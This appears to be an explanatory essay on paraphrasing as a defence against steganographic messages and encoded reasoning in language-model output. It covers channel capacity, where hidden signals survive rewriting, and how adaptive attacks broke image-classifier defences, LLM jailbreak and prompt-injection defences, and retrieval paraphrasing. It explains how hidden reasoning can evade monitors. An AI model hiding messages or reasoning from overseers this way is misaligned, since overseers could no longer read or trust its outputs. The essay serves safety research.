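# Paraphrasing as a defence against hidden messages in AI output, and whether it can survive adaptive attackers

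## How can ordinary text hide a message, and how would rewriting remove it?

Steganography is the practice of hiding a message in something that looks innocent, so that observers do not suspect it is there. Cryptography makes a message unreadable but does not hide its existence. In an early example of steganography, the Greeks received warning of Xerxes' invasion from a message hidden under the wax of a writing tablet. *Stretching the Limits of Steganography* (Anderson, 1996) describes a modern case from the 1980s, when Margaret Thatcher, irritated by leaks of cabinet documents, apparently had word processors programmed to record each minister's identity in the spacing between words.

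Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce enormous amounts of fluent text, which other programs often read before any person does. A model could in principle hide information in that text, either to pass it to another system or to help its own later reasoning. The usual proposal for preventing this is to have a trusted model, the paraphraser, rewrite the text, changing its form but keeping its meaning, and to pass on only the rewritten version.

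### The prisoners and the warden

The cryptographer Gustavus Simmons introduced the standard model of hidden communication in 1983. Two accomplices in separate cells want to plan an escape. The warden lets them exchange letters, but only if he can read everything in them, so they have to hide their plans in letters that seem to contain no secret. Simmons had arms control in mind. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted to place sensors in each other's nuclear facilities that would report, for example, the number of missiles but not their location, and each side needed to know whether the other's sensors could secretly send more information than the treaty allowed.

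Later writers call the prisoners Alice and Bob and the warden Willy. Alice, the sender, and Bob, the receiver, share a code that specifies which feature of a letter matters and what it stands for. The decoder is whatever tries to recover the message from the text. By convention, Willy knows the general method but not the secret key, because a scheme that fails once its method is known is of little use.

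Willy can be a passive warden, who reads each letter and decides whether to let it through, or an active one, who alters letters in transit whether or not he suspects anything. American postal censors in the Second World War were active wardens. They deleted lovers' X's, shifted the hands of watches, replaced loose stamps and rephrased telegrams. Anderson relates that when one censor changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased", the recipient wrote back to ask "is father dead or deceased?", suggesting that the exact word had carried a hidden meaning.

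A paraphraser is an active warden of the same kind. In the telegram example, the censor could damage a code without finding it, but the two words were not perfectly interchangeable to the recipient. Anderson gives two conditions under which an active warden can block a hidden channel completely. The warden's model of the communication must be at least as good as the prisoners', and the hidden information must separate cleanly from the honest content, so that he can replace the hidden information with noise without changing the rest. If the two can't be separated cleanly, he can only reduce how much hidden information gets through.

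### Two worries about language models

The closest match to the prisoners' problem is hidden communication between AI systems. One model writes a report, a piece of code or a set of notes, and another model, or a later copy of the same one, reads it. A human or automated overseer inspects the text and finds nothing odd.

The other worry is that a single model could hide messages to itself. Many models write out intermediate reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they give a final answer, and developers read it to check what the model is doing. *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning* (Roger and Greenblatt, 2023) examines encoded reasoning, in which a model hides information in its written reasoning and uses it later in the same task. Roger and Greenblatt suggest that ordinary training could cause this, because it rewards correct answers and may also penalise reasoning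 steps that are too long or that graders dislike. A model that hid those steps but still benefited from them would score well on both counts.

Encoded reasoning is harder for a model than passing on a hidden message. The model has to work out an intermediate result, write it down in disguise, read it back and use it to compute the next result, all while producing a sensible text about something else. Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (2026) measured the difference in *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard*. They call disguised reasoning "steganographic reasoning" and keep "encoded reasoning" for illegible text that isn't made to look innocent. They gave a mid-sized open model a code and trained it by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries things and receives rewards. It learned to pass on given values almost perfectly within about a hundred training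 steps. When it had to compute inside the disguise, it had reached only 69% accuracy after 760 steps, on a task where guessing gives 50%.

The exception came when the visible task left many arbitrary choices open. The same model then learned to reason in disguise within about twenty steps. According to Schulz and colleagues, nobody has yet observed this behaviour in a production model, but the exception suggests that the amount of free choice in a text matters a great deal.

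### How much room a text has

Suppose someone asks a model how to boil an egg, and eight replies would serve equally well. If the sender and receiver have numbered the replies in advance, the choice of reply conveys a number from one to eight.

Shannon (1948) showed how to measure this in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*. He argued that what matters for communication is that the message is selected from a set of possible messages, and that its meaning is irrelevant to the engineering problem. A choice between two equally likely options carries one bit, and a choice among N equally likely options carries log₂ N bits, so the eight replies can carry three bits.

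Options are seldom equally likely. For options with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, Shannon defined the entropy as

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

which is the average amount of choice, in bits. If a model opens its answers in one of four ways, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, the entropy is 1.75 bits, a little less than the 2 bits of four equal options. If one opening is nearly certain, the entropy is close to zero. A sender who wants to look ordinary has to use each option about as often as an honest writer would, and for that reason entropy limits what the choice can hide.

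Ordinary prose has considerable room for hidden messages. Shannon estimated that the structure of the language determines about half of what people write in English and that the writer chooses the other half freely. With 26 letters and a space, that free half comes to roughly 2.4 bits per character, or nearly 5,000 bits on a page of 2,000 characters. The room for a hidden message is smaller than this, because Shannon's figure ignores patterns longer than about eight letters and because most of the free choice goes into saying what the writer has to say. Anderson expresses the second point as a bound, with hidden capacity at most H(E) − H(M), where H(M) is the entropy of the permitted cover texts and H(E) is that of the permitted encodings. A news agency, for example, has to report events more or less as they happened, so it can hide a message only in the latitude that remains.

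### What survives a noisy rewrite

Entropy describes the text as the sender wrote it. A rewriter then disturbs the text, and the receiver has to guess. Call the hidden message M and the decoder's guess M̂. The mutual information between them is

I(M; M̂) = H(M) − H(M | M̂)

The number of bits that get through is the uncertainty about the message before the text arrives, minus the uncertainty that remains once the decoder has made its guess (the conditional entropy). Roger and Greenblatt use this quantity to judge paraphrasers.

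Channel capacity is the largest number of bits per use that anyone can send reliably through a noisy channel. It equals the mutual information under the best possible use of that channel. The smallest standard example is a channel that carries one binary signal at a time and flips it with probability p. Its capacity is

C = 1 − h(p), where h(p) = p log₂(1/p) + (1 − p) log₂(1/(1 − p))

For p = 0.1, the two parts of h(p) are about 0.33 and 0.14, which add up to 0.47, so the capacity is about 0.53 bits per choice (MacKay, 2003). A rewriter that reversed one hidden choice in ten would therefore remove nearly half of the capacity, but would leave about 530 bits for every thousand choices. Shannon proved that a sender who spreads the message over enough choices can use any rate below capacity with as few errors as desired, and that no sender can reliably exceed capacity.

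By this formula, a rewriter that reverses four choices in ten still lets through about 0.029 bits per choice, or 29 bits per thousand choices, even though the text looks thoroughly scrambled. That is too little for a long plan but plenty for a yes or no. Capacity reaches zero only at p = 0.5, where the rewritten choices are independent of the original ones.

A real paraphraser is more complicated than this channel. It merges sentences, drops some words and keeps others, so no single p describes it and no one can simply calculate its capacity. Experimenters can instead build a code, send messages through the paraphraser and measure how much information arrives. This gives only a lower bound on the capacity, since a better code might get more through, and finding an upper bound needs further argument.

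### Layout, wording and meaning

How much rewriting disturbs a hidden signal depends on where the signal is in the text. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) divides the possible places into structural, syntactic and semantic.

Layout is how the text appears on the page. A list can use numbers or dashes without changing its content, and Thatcher's word spacing is another example. Wording is the choice among expressions that mean the same thing, such as "big" or "large", or an active or passive sentence. Meaning is what the text says. A model asked for a mammal that does not walk on land can answer with a whale or a dolphin. Both answers are correct and look natural, and the choice between them can carry one bit of the message.

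Anderson's notion of an equivalence class applies here if we group all texts with the same meaning into one class. A signal in layout or wording depends on which text in the class the sender picked. A paraphraser replaces that text with another from the same class, and if its choice within the class does not depend on the sender's, the signal is gone. A signal in the meaning depends on which class the sender picked. It survives a faithful paraphrase, which has to stay in that class and so cannot change the whale into a dolphin.

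The telegram about the father shows that the boundary between wording and meaning is not sharp. A message may also be hidden in how an argument proceeds. Zhou and May (2026), in *Conceptual Steganography*, found that signals carried by patterns of reasoning withstood paraphrase better than signals carried by keywords, though a paraphraser informed of the strategy blocked much of the channel.

### What people propose to do with rewriting

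The simplest proposal is to pass whatever one model writes for another through a paraphraser first. The paraphraser has to be trustworthy, so it is usually a weaker model. Roger and Greenblatt want it to be too weak to read the hidden information, and so unable to preserve it, but good enough to keep the useful content intact. They think a model can meet both requirements, since restating an answer is often easier than producing one. In their 2023 experiments, under the right conditions, paraphrasing limited the best codes they built to about 3 bits of hidden information per kilobyte of text.

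Because a model keeps reading its own chain of thought as it writes, Roger and Greenblatt suggest paraphrasing at several points along a long chain. Each stretch can then pass only a few hidden bits to the next, too few to hold the intermediate results of a long hidden computation. A reader's comment on *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do*, a 2025 post by Fabien Roger, describes a stricter version in which the model stops after every chunk, another model paraphrases the chunk, and the first model continues from the paraphrase, so that it never sees its own wording. Short chains are harder to protect, because a paraphraser that gets only a few words at a time has few ways to reword them.

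Rewriting can also test for hidden messages. If a paraphrase of a model's reasoning works as well as the original, the original wording probably carried nothing essential. Anwar and colleagues describe how Anthropic applied this test to its Claude Opus 4.6 model. The evaluators collect reasoning that led to correct answers and have another model paraphrase it. They then train two copies of an earlier version of the model, one on the original reasoning and one on the paraphrases. If the copy trained on the originals does clearly better, that counts as evidence of a hidden code. If the two do equally well, there may have been no code, or the code may have survived the paraphrasing.

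Paraphrasing that lets a few hidden bits through may still be worth using as a filter, because it slows down whatever depends on them. If it is used as a diagnostic, though, those bits can lead to a clean result for a model whose output contains hidden messages.

### Compression and paraphrase

Some proposals use compression instead of paraphrase, or use both. Compression here means shortening a text or putting it into a standard form. Ordinary file compression would not remove a hidden message, because the receiver can undo it and recover every character.

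A paraphraser replaces a text with another that has the same meaning, but it usually keeps something of the original, such as a phrase or the order of the points. An ideal compressor would reduce all texts with the same meaning to a single version, so their wording and layout could not carry a hidden message. No existing model does this for natural language, but a strict template or a very short summary partly achieves it.

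A summary also discards content, which can remove part of a meaning-level signal along with detail that readers may need. It still has to keep some content, and the choice of what to say remains. Anderson points out that if perfect compression of letters existed, Alice could encrypt her message, run the result through the decompressor and get a comprehensible letter. Willy would have to pass it, because it would contain no redundancy for him to remove. He can do his job only because real compression is imperfect, and the side with the better model of what ordinary letters look like then succeeds.

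### The adaptive attacker

The discussion so far has assumed that the sender's code is fixed, but an adaptive attacker knows the defence and designs the attack to defeat it. In research on image classifiers, which are programs that identify what a picture shows, several teams proposed defences called input transformations. These change a picture before it is classified, in order to destroy any malicious alteration. Many looked effective until attackers took the transformation into account. Paraphrasing similarly alters a text before it reaches the reader, in the hope of destroying small, deliberate choices that the defender cannot see.

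How well paraphrasing works depends heavily on whether the model or the paraphraser is trained last. Roger and Greenblatt assume that "the paraphraser plays second", meaning that developers freeze the untrusted model before training a paraphraser against it. They therefore set aside attacks that search for forms of answer the paraphraser handles badly, since further training of the paraphraser would fix those weaknesses. But developers may instead keep training the model while its text passes through a fixed paraphraser. Training can then favour any signals that survive paraphrasing and help to earn reward, even if the model does not know that the paraphraser exists.

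It is unclear whether paraphrasing would fail, as the image defences did, once a sender adapts to it. The answer affects what a test would have to show before anyone relied on a paraphraser, and whether any defence can guarantee a limit on how many hidden bits get past it.

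## Why did input transformations fail to protect classifiers from adaptive attackers?

An adversarial example is a picture that someone has altered so slightly that people see no difference, but an image classifier mislabels it. In *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017) show a photograph of a king penguin that a standard classifier labels correctly. After they add a faint pattern, the classifier labels it a chihuahua.

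More exactly, if f is the classifier, x a picture and y its correct label, an adversarial example is a picture x′ with

f(x′) ≠ y and ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

where ε is the largest change the rules of the test allow. Researchers measure the change either as the largest alteration to any single pixel value or as the ordinary Euclidean distance across all of them. On a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), a common limit for single values is 0.031, or 8 brightness steps out of 256.

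Attackers find such pictures with the same calculus that developers use for training. The loss L(x, y) measures how wrong the classifier's answer is. Its gradient ∇L gives, for every pixel, the direction and speed at which the loss changes as the pixel gets brighter. Developers use gradients to adjust a network's weights and lower the loss. An attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the pixels to raise it. The quickest method takes a single step,

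x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x, y))

which moves every pixel by the full allowance in the harmful direction. Stronger attacks take hundreds or thousands of small steps, recompute the gradient after each one, and pull the picture back whenever it strays beyond the limit.

### Changing the picture first

Input transformations exploit the attacker's alteration being closely fitted to the exact pixels. A transformation g is applied before the classifier f, so the system computes f(g(x)) instead of f(x). The transformation should preserve the content of an unaltered picture but destroy the attacker's fine pattern.

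In *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017) tried five transformations on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories. Three were simple: cropping and rescaling the picture, reducing each colour value to 3 bits, and JPEG compression. The other two rebuilt the picture. Total variation minimisation drops about half of the pixel values at random and computes a smooth picture that fits the rest. Quilting replaces each 5-by-5-pixel patch with a similar one from a store of a million patches cut from clean photographs, so the result contains no pixel that the attacker touched.

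The network that Guo and colleagues used classified 76% of the photographs correctly without an attack and almost none under attack. Averaging its predictions over thirty random crops raised accuracy on attacked pictures to 40–60%, and the two rebuilding methods raised it to 30–40%. Retraining the network on transformed pictures helped much more. Guo and colleagues reported that their best defences stopped 60% of strong attacks by someone who had the network's weights and 90% of those by someone who did not.

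Neither attack took the transformation into account. Guo and colleagues wrote that the critical property of a transformation is whether an attacker can build it into the attack, and they dismissed one common filter because gradients pass through it easily. They expected quilting and total variation minimisation to stop attackers because both are hard to differentiate and involve random choices. They left attacks designed specifically against their transformations to future work.

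Xie and colleagues relied only on randomness. Their system enlarges each picture from 299 pixels a side to a random size of up to 330, places it at a random position in a frame of 331, and fills the gaps with black. There are 12,528 possible combinations of size and position. The classifier needs no retraining, and its accuracy on clean pictures fell by at most 2.7 percentage points in their tests.

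Xie and colleagues tested their random layers against three attackers. A strong many-step attack that ignored the defence cut one standard network's accuracy from 100% to zero without the layers, but only to 96.9% with them. An attacker who prepared for one fixed pattern did no better. An attacker who prepared for 21 patterns at once cut accuracy to 62.9% with the strong attack and to 32.8% with a cruder one-step attack. Xie and colleagues considered an attack on all the patterns "computationally impossible", but the strong attack became far more effective when it covered fewer than one in five hundred of them.

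*Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) reports that the method also came second in the defence track of a contest at the 2017 NIPS conference, where it was combined with a network already trained on adversarial examples. The combination scored 0.924, compared with 0.773 for the network alone. All 107 defences had to classify pictures produced by the same pool of 156 attacks, so the score measured resistance to attacks that nobody had designed against this defence in particular.

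Other teams used generative models, which learn what ordinary pictures look like and can produce new ones. PixelDefend searches near the incoming picture for the most probable picture and classifies that one. Defense-GAN replaces the picture with the closest one its generator can make. This approach is called purification, and it assumes that adversarial pictures are improbable, so moving to a more probable picture should remove the attack. The PixelDefend paper reported 46% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories, for a network with no other protection.

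### Obfuscated gradients

An attack can fail because no adversarial example lies within the limit, or because many do but the search doesn't find them. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, showed that most of the new defences stopped attacks only in the second way. They called the cause obfuscated gradients, meaning that the design of the defence denies the attacker a useful gradient without removing the weakness. They found three ways this happens.

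A computation shatters gradients when one of its steps has no derivative or a misleading one. For example, cutting colour values down to 3 bits rounds each value to the nearest of eight levels. Pixels at 0.490 and 0.495 both become 0.429, but a pixel at 0.505 becomes 0.571. The slope at 0.490 is exactly zero, so an attacker following the gradient would leave that pixel alone, even though a tiny increase would make the rounded value jump.

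Gradients are stochastic when the defence makes random choices. For example, if the defence resizes images at random, the attacker computes a gradient for one resizing but the system then applies another, so the gradient no longer gives the right direction for changing the image.

Gradients vanish or explode when a defence runs the picture through a long chain of computations, as purification does, because the gradient is a product with one factor for each computation. Fifty factors of 0.5 multiply to less than 10⁻¹⁵, and fifty factors of 1.5 multiply to more than 600 million. An attacker can't use a gradient that small or that large to choose the next step.

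Athalye and colleagues also described the symptoms of an attack whose search is stuck. The search is probably stuck if a one-step attack does better than one that takes many steps, or if an attacker without full access does better than one with it. The same suspicion arises if random guessing finds adversarial examples that the gradient missed, if allowing larger changes doesn't raise the success rate, or if an attacker with no limit on changes still fails on some pictures, since that attacker could simply substitute a picture of something else. Xie and colleagues' results had shown the first symptom. Their one-step attack did more damage than the strong many-step attack, although the two also differed in how large a change they made.

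### Getting past a step that has no gradient

Athalye and colleagues introduced backward pass differentiable approximation to deal with shattered gradients. Computing a gradient takes a forward pass, which runs the picture through every step to produce an answer, and a backward pass, which works from the answer back to the pixels, multiplying the slopes along the way. A step with no usable slope blocks only the backward pass, so the attacker can keep the real step in the forward pass and replace it with a smooth approximation in the backward pass.

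For most input transformations, the stand-in is easy to find. The defender wants honest pictures to come through recognisable, so g(x) has to be close to x. The simplest smooth function with that property is the one that does nothing at all, and its slope is 1 everywhere. The attacker therefore uses

∇ₓ f(g(x)) at x = x̂ ≈ ∇ₓ f(x) at x = g(x̂)

The attacker transforms the current picture x̂, computes the classifier's gradient at the transformed picture, and applies that gradient to the untransformed one. In the rounding example, the attacker acts as if brightening the pixel by 0.01 also brightened its rounded value by 0.01. This is false at almost every point, but if the classifier responds to that pixel's brightness, the attacker keeps pushing the pixel in the right direction, and it soon crosses 0.5, where its rounded value jumps.

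Each step of the attack is slightly wrong, so the attack needs more steps. Athalye and colleagues found that these errors mattered little over many steps. They also found that the attack has to keep the real transformation in the forward pass. Using the stand-in for both the forward and backward passes worked far less well, and it did not work at all against PixelDefend.

The attacker can approximate g in this way because g must keep pictures recognisable for the classifier to work. A transformation that changed pictures beyond recognition would be hard to approximate in this way, but the classifier could not classify the results.

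### Averaging over random transformations

The answer to random defences is called expectation over transformation. The attacker stops trying to fool the classifier under one particular transformation t and tries to raise the average score of the wrong label over all the transformations the defence might draw. The gradient of an average equals the average of the gradients,

∇E[f(t(x))] = E[∇f(t(x))]

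so the attacker can compute an ordinary gradient for each of several random draws and take the mean.

A picture with two pixels, x₁ and x₂, is enough to show the effect. Suppose the defence mirrors the picture half the time, which swaps the pixels. Suppose the classifier's score for the wrong label is f(a, b) = 3a − b, where a is the left pixel it receives and b is the right one.

If the defence does not swap x₁ and x₂, the wrong label's score is 3x₁ − x₂ and its gradient is (3, −1). If it does, the score is 3x₂ − x₁ and the gradient is (−1, 3). An attacker who ignores the defence follows (3, −1), brightening x₁ by 0.1 and darkening x₂ by 0.1. This raises the wrong label's score by 0.4 without a swap and lowers it by 0.4 with one. If the score must rise by 0.15 for the classifier to choose the wrong label, the attack works only when there is no swap, which is half of the time.

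The mean of the two gradients is (1, 1), so an attacker who averages them brightens both pixels. The score rises by 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 whether or not the defence swaps the pixels, so the attack always works. The average score, ½(3x₁ − x₂) + ½(3x₂ − x₁) = x₁ + x₂, also has gradient (1, 1).

Randomness reduced the attacker's gain from 0.4 to 0.2. It would have stopped the attack if the two cases had required opposite changes. With f(a, b) = a − b, the gradients are (1, −1) and (−1, 1), their mean is zero, and no change to the picture helps the attacker on average. But the swap then also cancels the average effect of any real difference between the two pixels, so the classifier can no longer use that difference. A random transformation that preserves the information a classifier uses tends to preserve directions an attacker can use as well.

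The number of possible transformations hardly matters, because the attacker needs only a few of the 12,528 patterns, drawn at random, for each step. In the two-pixel example, the gradient from a single draw is off by 2 in each component. The mean of 100 draws is typically off by 0.2, whether the defence has two patterns or two million with the same spread. Errors in successive steps also tend to cancel. Against one defence that switched off parts of the network at random, Athalye and colleagues needed only ten draws per step.

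How easily an attacker can average away random noise depends on their access. Khan, Khan and colleagues (2019), in *Thwarting finite difference adversarial attacks with output randomization*, added random noise to the probabilities a classifier returns. An attacker with full access to the network overcame the noise by averaging a few samples. Attackers who could only submit pictures and read the outputs had to estimate each slope from the difference between two noisy outputs. Dividing that difference by a very small step magnifies the noise. These attackers' success rate stayed much lower even when they averaged.

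### Nine defences, before and after

Athalye and colleagues used these methods against the defences in all nine papers accepted to ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that argued for robustness against an attacker with full access without offering a mathematical proof. Seven of the nine defences relied on obfuscated gradients. The attacks broke six of those seven completely and one partly, under the same limits that each paper had set for its attackers.

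The table gives figures for four defences that alter or recode the input. The figures come from different data sets and limits, so only the two numbers within each row are comparable.

| Defence | What it does to the picture | Accuracy under attack, as first reported | Accuracy under the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues, strongest version | Rebuilds it from random pixels or clean patches | over 60% | 0% |
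| Xie and colleagues | Resizes it and pads it at random | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Replaces it with a more probable picture nearby | 46% | 9% |
| Thermometer encoding | Turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros | 50% | 0% |

Averaging alone defeated Guo and colleagues' cropping, and the do-nothing stand-in alone defeated their JPEG compression and 3-bit colours. Quilting and total variation minimisation required both techniques. The attack reduced the classifier's accuracy to zero using the smallest change that Guo and colleagues had considered, and it made the classifier give whatever wrong label the attacker had picked. Quilting may hold up better if the attacker doesn't know exactly how the defender carries it out, but then the protection depends on keeping those details secret.

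Athalye and colleagues attacked random resizing under a stricter test, counting a picture as successful only if it fooled the classifier on all ten random draws. Their attack passed this test every time. The earlier attack had overfitted to its 21 fixed patterns, finding changes that worked on those and few others. Athalye and colleagues avoided this by making fresh random draws at every step, so they never needed the computation that had seemed impossible.

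Of these defences, only Defense-GAN partly withstood attack. Athalye and colleagues searched the pictures that its generator can produce and found adversarial examples among them. A perfect version of Defense-GAN would leave such a picture unchanged, because the closest picture the generator can make is the picture itself. The reasoning behind purification was therefore mistaken, because some adversarial pictures are ordinary by the defender's own standard. The actual program searches imperfectly and alters even these pictures slightly, which made that attack fail. A second attack, using the backward approximation, succeeded on 45% of pictures and left accuracy at 55%. The program's imperfect search protected the rest, and a better version of the defence would remove that protection.

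With thermometer encoding, a weak attack undermined the defence's training as well as its evaluation. Its designers combined the encoding with training on adversarial examples and reported 80% accuracy under attack. Athalye and colleagues reduced that to 30%, which is lower than the same kind of training achieves without the encoding. The network had been trained against an attack that the encoding hampered, so it never learned to resist a stronger one. There had also been a warning sign here, because adversarial images made on a different network had already reduced accuracy to 67%, while an attacker with full access had supposedly reduced it only to 80%.

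### Better tests and the same result

Defenders responded to the criticism by testing against adaptive attacks more often. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that almost no new defences were tested this way in 2017, about a third were in 2018, and nearly all were by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues chose thirteen recent defences from the three main machine-learning conferences, each to illustrate a different idea, and beat all thirteen. In most cases, accuracy dropped to that of a network with no defence. When sent the results, every design team agreed that the attacks worked, except one that did not reply.

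Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques to break the thirteen defences. The designers had usually tested their own defence with an attack that broke an earlier one, changing it little. Often the attack was more complicated than necessary. Many evaluations also set the attack to maximise the wrong quantity, so even a perfect search would have produced an image that didn't fool the system. Tramèr and colleagues kept their own attacks simple, aimed them at the one or two components each defence depended on, and changed the objective until ordinary methods could handle it. When gradients remained poor, they sometimes did better with attacks that use no gradients and only query the system. They concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because no single strategy would have beaten all thirteen defences. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defences in computer vision* (2021),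 a survey, also makes the point that people have to design the attack by hand for each defence.

Several of the thirteen defences altered the input at random. ME-Net drops pixels and reconstructs the image from the rest, much like total variation minimisation, and Mixup Inference blends the image with others before classifying it. Tramèr and colleagues say that some of the methods they broke might still improve robustness in another form, but they objected that the published tests gave no good reason to believe this.

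Some researchers tried to make the gradient even harder to recover. Xiao and Zheng (2019), in *One Man's Trash is Another Man's Treasure*, acknowledged the consensus that input transformations were vulnerable and set out to overturn it. Their transformation adds strong adversarial noise to the input, computed step by step against one network, and a second network learns to classify the noisy result. When the transformation took one or two steps, the backward approximation still found adversarial examples. With more than four steps, its errors accumulated and it found hardly any. Xiao and Zheng reported better robustness than any earlier method, including training on adversarial examples.

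They tested their defence more thoroughly than most, but they relied on a form of argument that had failed before. It explains why each known way of estimating a gradient fails, which leaves open whether an untried method could still find adversarial examples. Athalye and colleagues point out that a defence must be shown to resist every possible attack, because one successful attack is enough to break it.

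Researchers revived purification with diffusion models, which generate pictures by removing noise in many small steps. The defender adds enough noise to mask the attacker's alteration, then has the model clean the picture. The added noise makes the gradient random, and calculating it through the many cleaning steps takes a lot of computation, so both obstacles from 2018 return. Minjong Lee and Dongwoo Kim re-examined these defences in 2023 and found that earlier tests had overestimated their robustness. Attacks that followed the gradient through the cleaning steps and averaged over the noise lowered the defended classifiers' accuracy, though not to zero.

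### What lasted

One of the two defences in the 2018 study that did not depend on obfuscated gradients was adversarial training in the form developed by Aleksander Madry and colleagues. (The other was a close relative with much weaker results.) Instead of cleaning the picture, it changes the network. Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss small. Adversarial training looks for weights that make the loss small on the worst picture within the limit,

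min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

Adversarial training builds an adaptive attacker into the defence from the start. In every round of training, a many-step attack searches for the most harmful change to each picture, and the network learns to classify the changed picture correctly. Athalye and colleagues could not reduce the network's accuracy below the level its designers had reported. Accuracy stayed at 47% on CIFAR-10 when the attack could change each pixel value by up to 0.031.

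That figure is credible but low, given that an undefended network classifies 95% of clean pictures correctly. Adversarial training also takes a lot of computation for large networks, and it protects mainly against the kind of change used in training. A network trained to resist small alterations to every pixel may still fail when someone changes a few pixels a lot. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), adversarial training remains robust in tests, but it scales poorly, doesn't carry over to other kinds of attack and lowers accuracy on clean pictures. The paper finds no defence that scales, has provable guarantees and is robust in practice across the attacks that matter for deployed systems.

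Randomized smoothing offers a proof. To classify a picture x, the system makes many copies, adds independent random noise from a bell curve of width σ to every pixel value of every copy, has the network classify them all, and returns the label with the most votes. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved in 2019 how far an attacker can move the picture without changing the outcome. If the winning label gets at least a share p_A of the votes and no other label gets more than p_B, the outcome stays the same for every alteration whose Euclidean size is below

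R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative bell curve. It turns a share into a number of standard deviations, so 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes about 1.28.

The proof works because the noisy copies of two nearby pictures overlap. If an attacker shifts the picture by a distance d that is small compared with σ, most noisy copies of the shifted picture could just as well have come from the original, and the network labels a copy the same way whichever picture it came from. At worst, the winning label's share of the votes drops from p_A to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ). For example, if σ = 0.5 and a label wins 90% of the votes, with the other 10% going to a single rival, a shift of 0.3 can reduce its share to about 75% at worst. The label can lose only if its share falls to one half, which takes a shift of at least 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64.

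Like random resizing, this defence uses randomness, but it does not depend on secrecy. The bound holds even if the attacker knows the network, the noise level and the theorem, and has unlimited computing power, because it covers every alteration of that size, not just those a search would find. In practice the system estimates the vote shares from a sample, so the certificate has a small, known probability of being wrong.

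However, the certificate covers only very small changes. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values, and a Euclidean distance of 0.64 spread evenly over them lets each change by less than half a brightness step. Adding more noise enlarges the certified radius but makes the pictures harder to classify. The theorem guarantees nothing beyond that radius, and attackers have exploited this. The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defences in computer vision* cites the Shadow Attack by Ghiasi and colleagues, which was designed against certified defences. Euclidean distance is a poor measure of what people notice, so the attack can make changes that are larger than the certificate allows for but still look natural. The system then issues a valid certificate for the wrong label.

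### The same pattern in language models

Language models also face adversarial inputs. In a jailbreak, a user words a request so that the model gives help its developers wanted it to refuse. In a prompt injection, someone plants instructions in a web page or email that a model will read while working for somebody else. There are now many more defences against both, and their designers mostly tested them on fixed lists of known attacks.

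In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve of these defences with attacks tuned to each one. These adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve, although most of the original evaluations had reported that attackers almost never succeeded. Two defences that add instructions or markings to the prompt let through as few as 1% of a fixed set of attacks but over 95% of the adaptive ones. For a model specially trained to ignore planted instructions, the figures were 2% and 96%.

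The exceptions were modest. One of the four filters that scan for malicious text limited attackers to a 71% success rate. A defence that runs the model twice and compares the results limited them to 76% when they did not know how it worked, but they reached 95% once they did, so most of its advantage came from secrecy.

Obfuscated gradients play little part in these results because gradients are of little help in attacking text. Text consists of separate words, which an attacker cannot change by small amounts the way they can change the brightness of a pixel. Nasr and colleagues found gradient methods unreliable for this reason and got most of their results from reinforcement learning, automated search that keeps and varies whatever works best, and a competition with more than 500 human participants. People succeeded in every case. On a selected set of tasks, automated search succeeded 69%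 of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded 100% of the time. A defence for text therefore gains little from being hard to differentiate, and testing it only with automated attacks can overstate its strength.

Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attackers ample computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence works, not how much effort it takes to break. They do not regard a defence as secure if a cluster of ordinary processors could overcome it in a day. Defenders may reasonably care about the effort too. As Nasr and colleagues say, filters take little computing power to run and stop careless attackers. They recommend filters as one limited part of a broader defence.

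None of the twelve defences was a paraphraser, but paraphrasing has been an obvious candidate for protecting a model's inputs, since an attack that depends on exact wording should fail when the wording changes. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this idea on systems that look up documents before they answer.

Such a system converts the user's question and every stored document into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and retrieves the documents whose numbers are closest to those of the question. Chang and colleagues showed that an attacker who can add one document to the store can usually get it retrieved by including a short optimised passage. The defence used a paraphrasing model to reword the user's question before the search, so that a document tuned to the original wording would no longer match.

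Paraphrasing the questions had little effect on most of the eleven collections that Chang and colleagues tested. The share of questions for which the planted document ranked in the top five results fell by less than ten percentage points on most of them. The largest drop was on a collection of medical papers about Covid-19, where the share fell to about 44%. Chang and colleagues then optimised the document against the average of several paraphrases of the question and tested it on paraphrases they had not used. This restored the attack's effectiveness on every collection. On one collection of scientific papers, the planted document reached the top five for 97.6% of the reworded questions, compared with 95.8% before they adapted the attack.

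This attack applies expectation over transformation to language, using paraphrases instead of random crops. The attacker needed no gradients, only the ability to submit text and read the resulting numbers. The method works for the same reason as in the two-pixel example. All paraphrases of a question share its meaning, and the retrieval system depends on that meaning, so a document that matches it will match the next paraphrase too.

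The retrieval experiment is a fairly easy case for the attacker, because the paraphraser reworded the user's question and left the planted document untouched. A paraphraser that guards against hidden messages rewrites the sender's text, and the experiment doesn't show whether a sender can average over those rewrites in the same way.

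## What did the first tests of paraphrasing against hidden messages measure?

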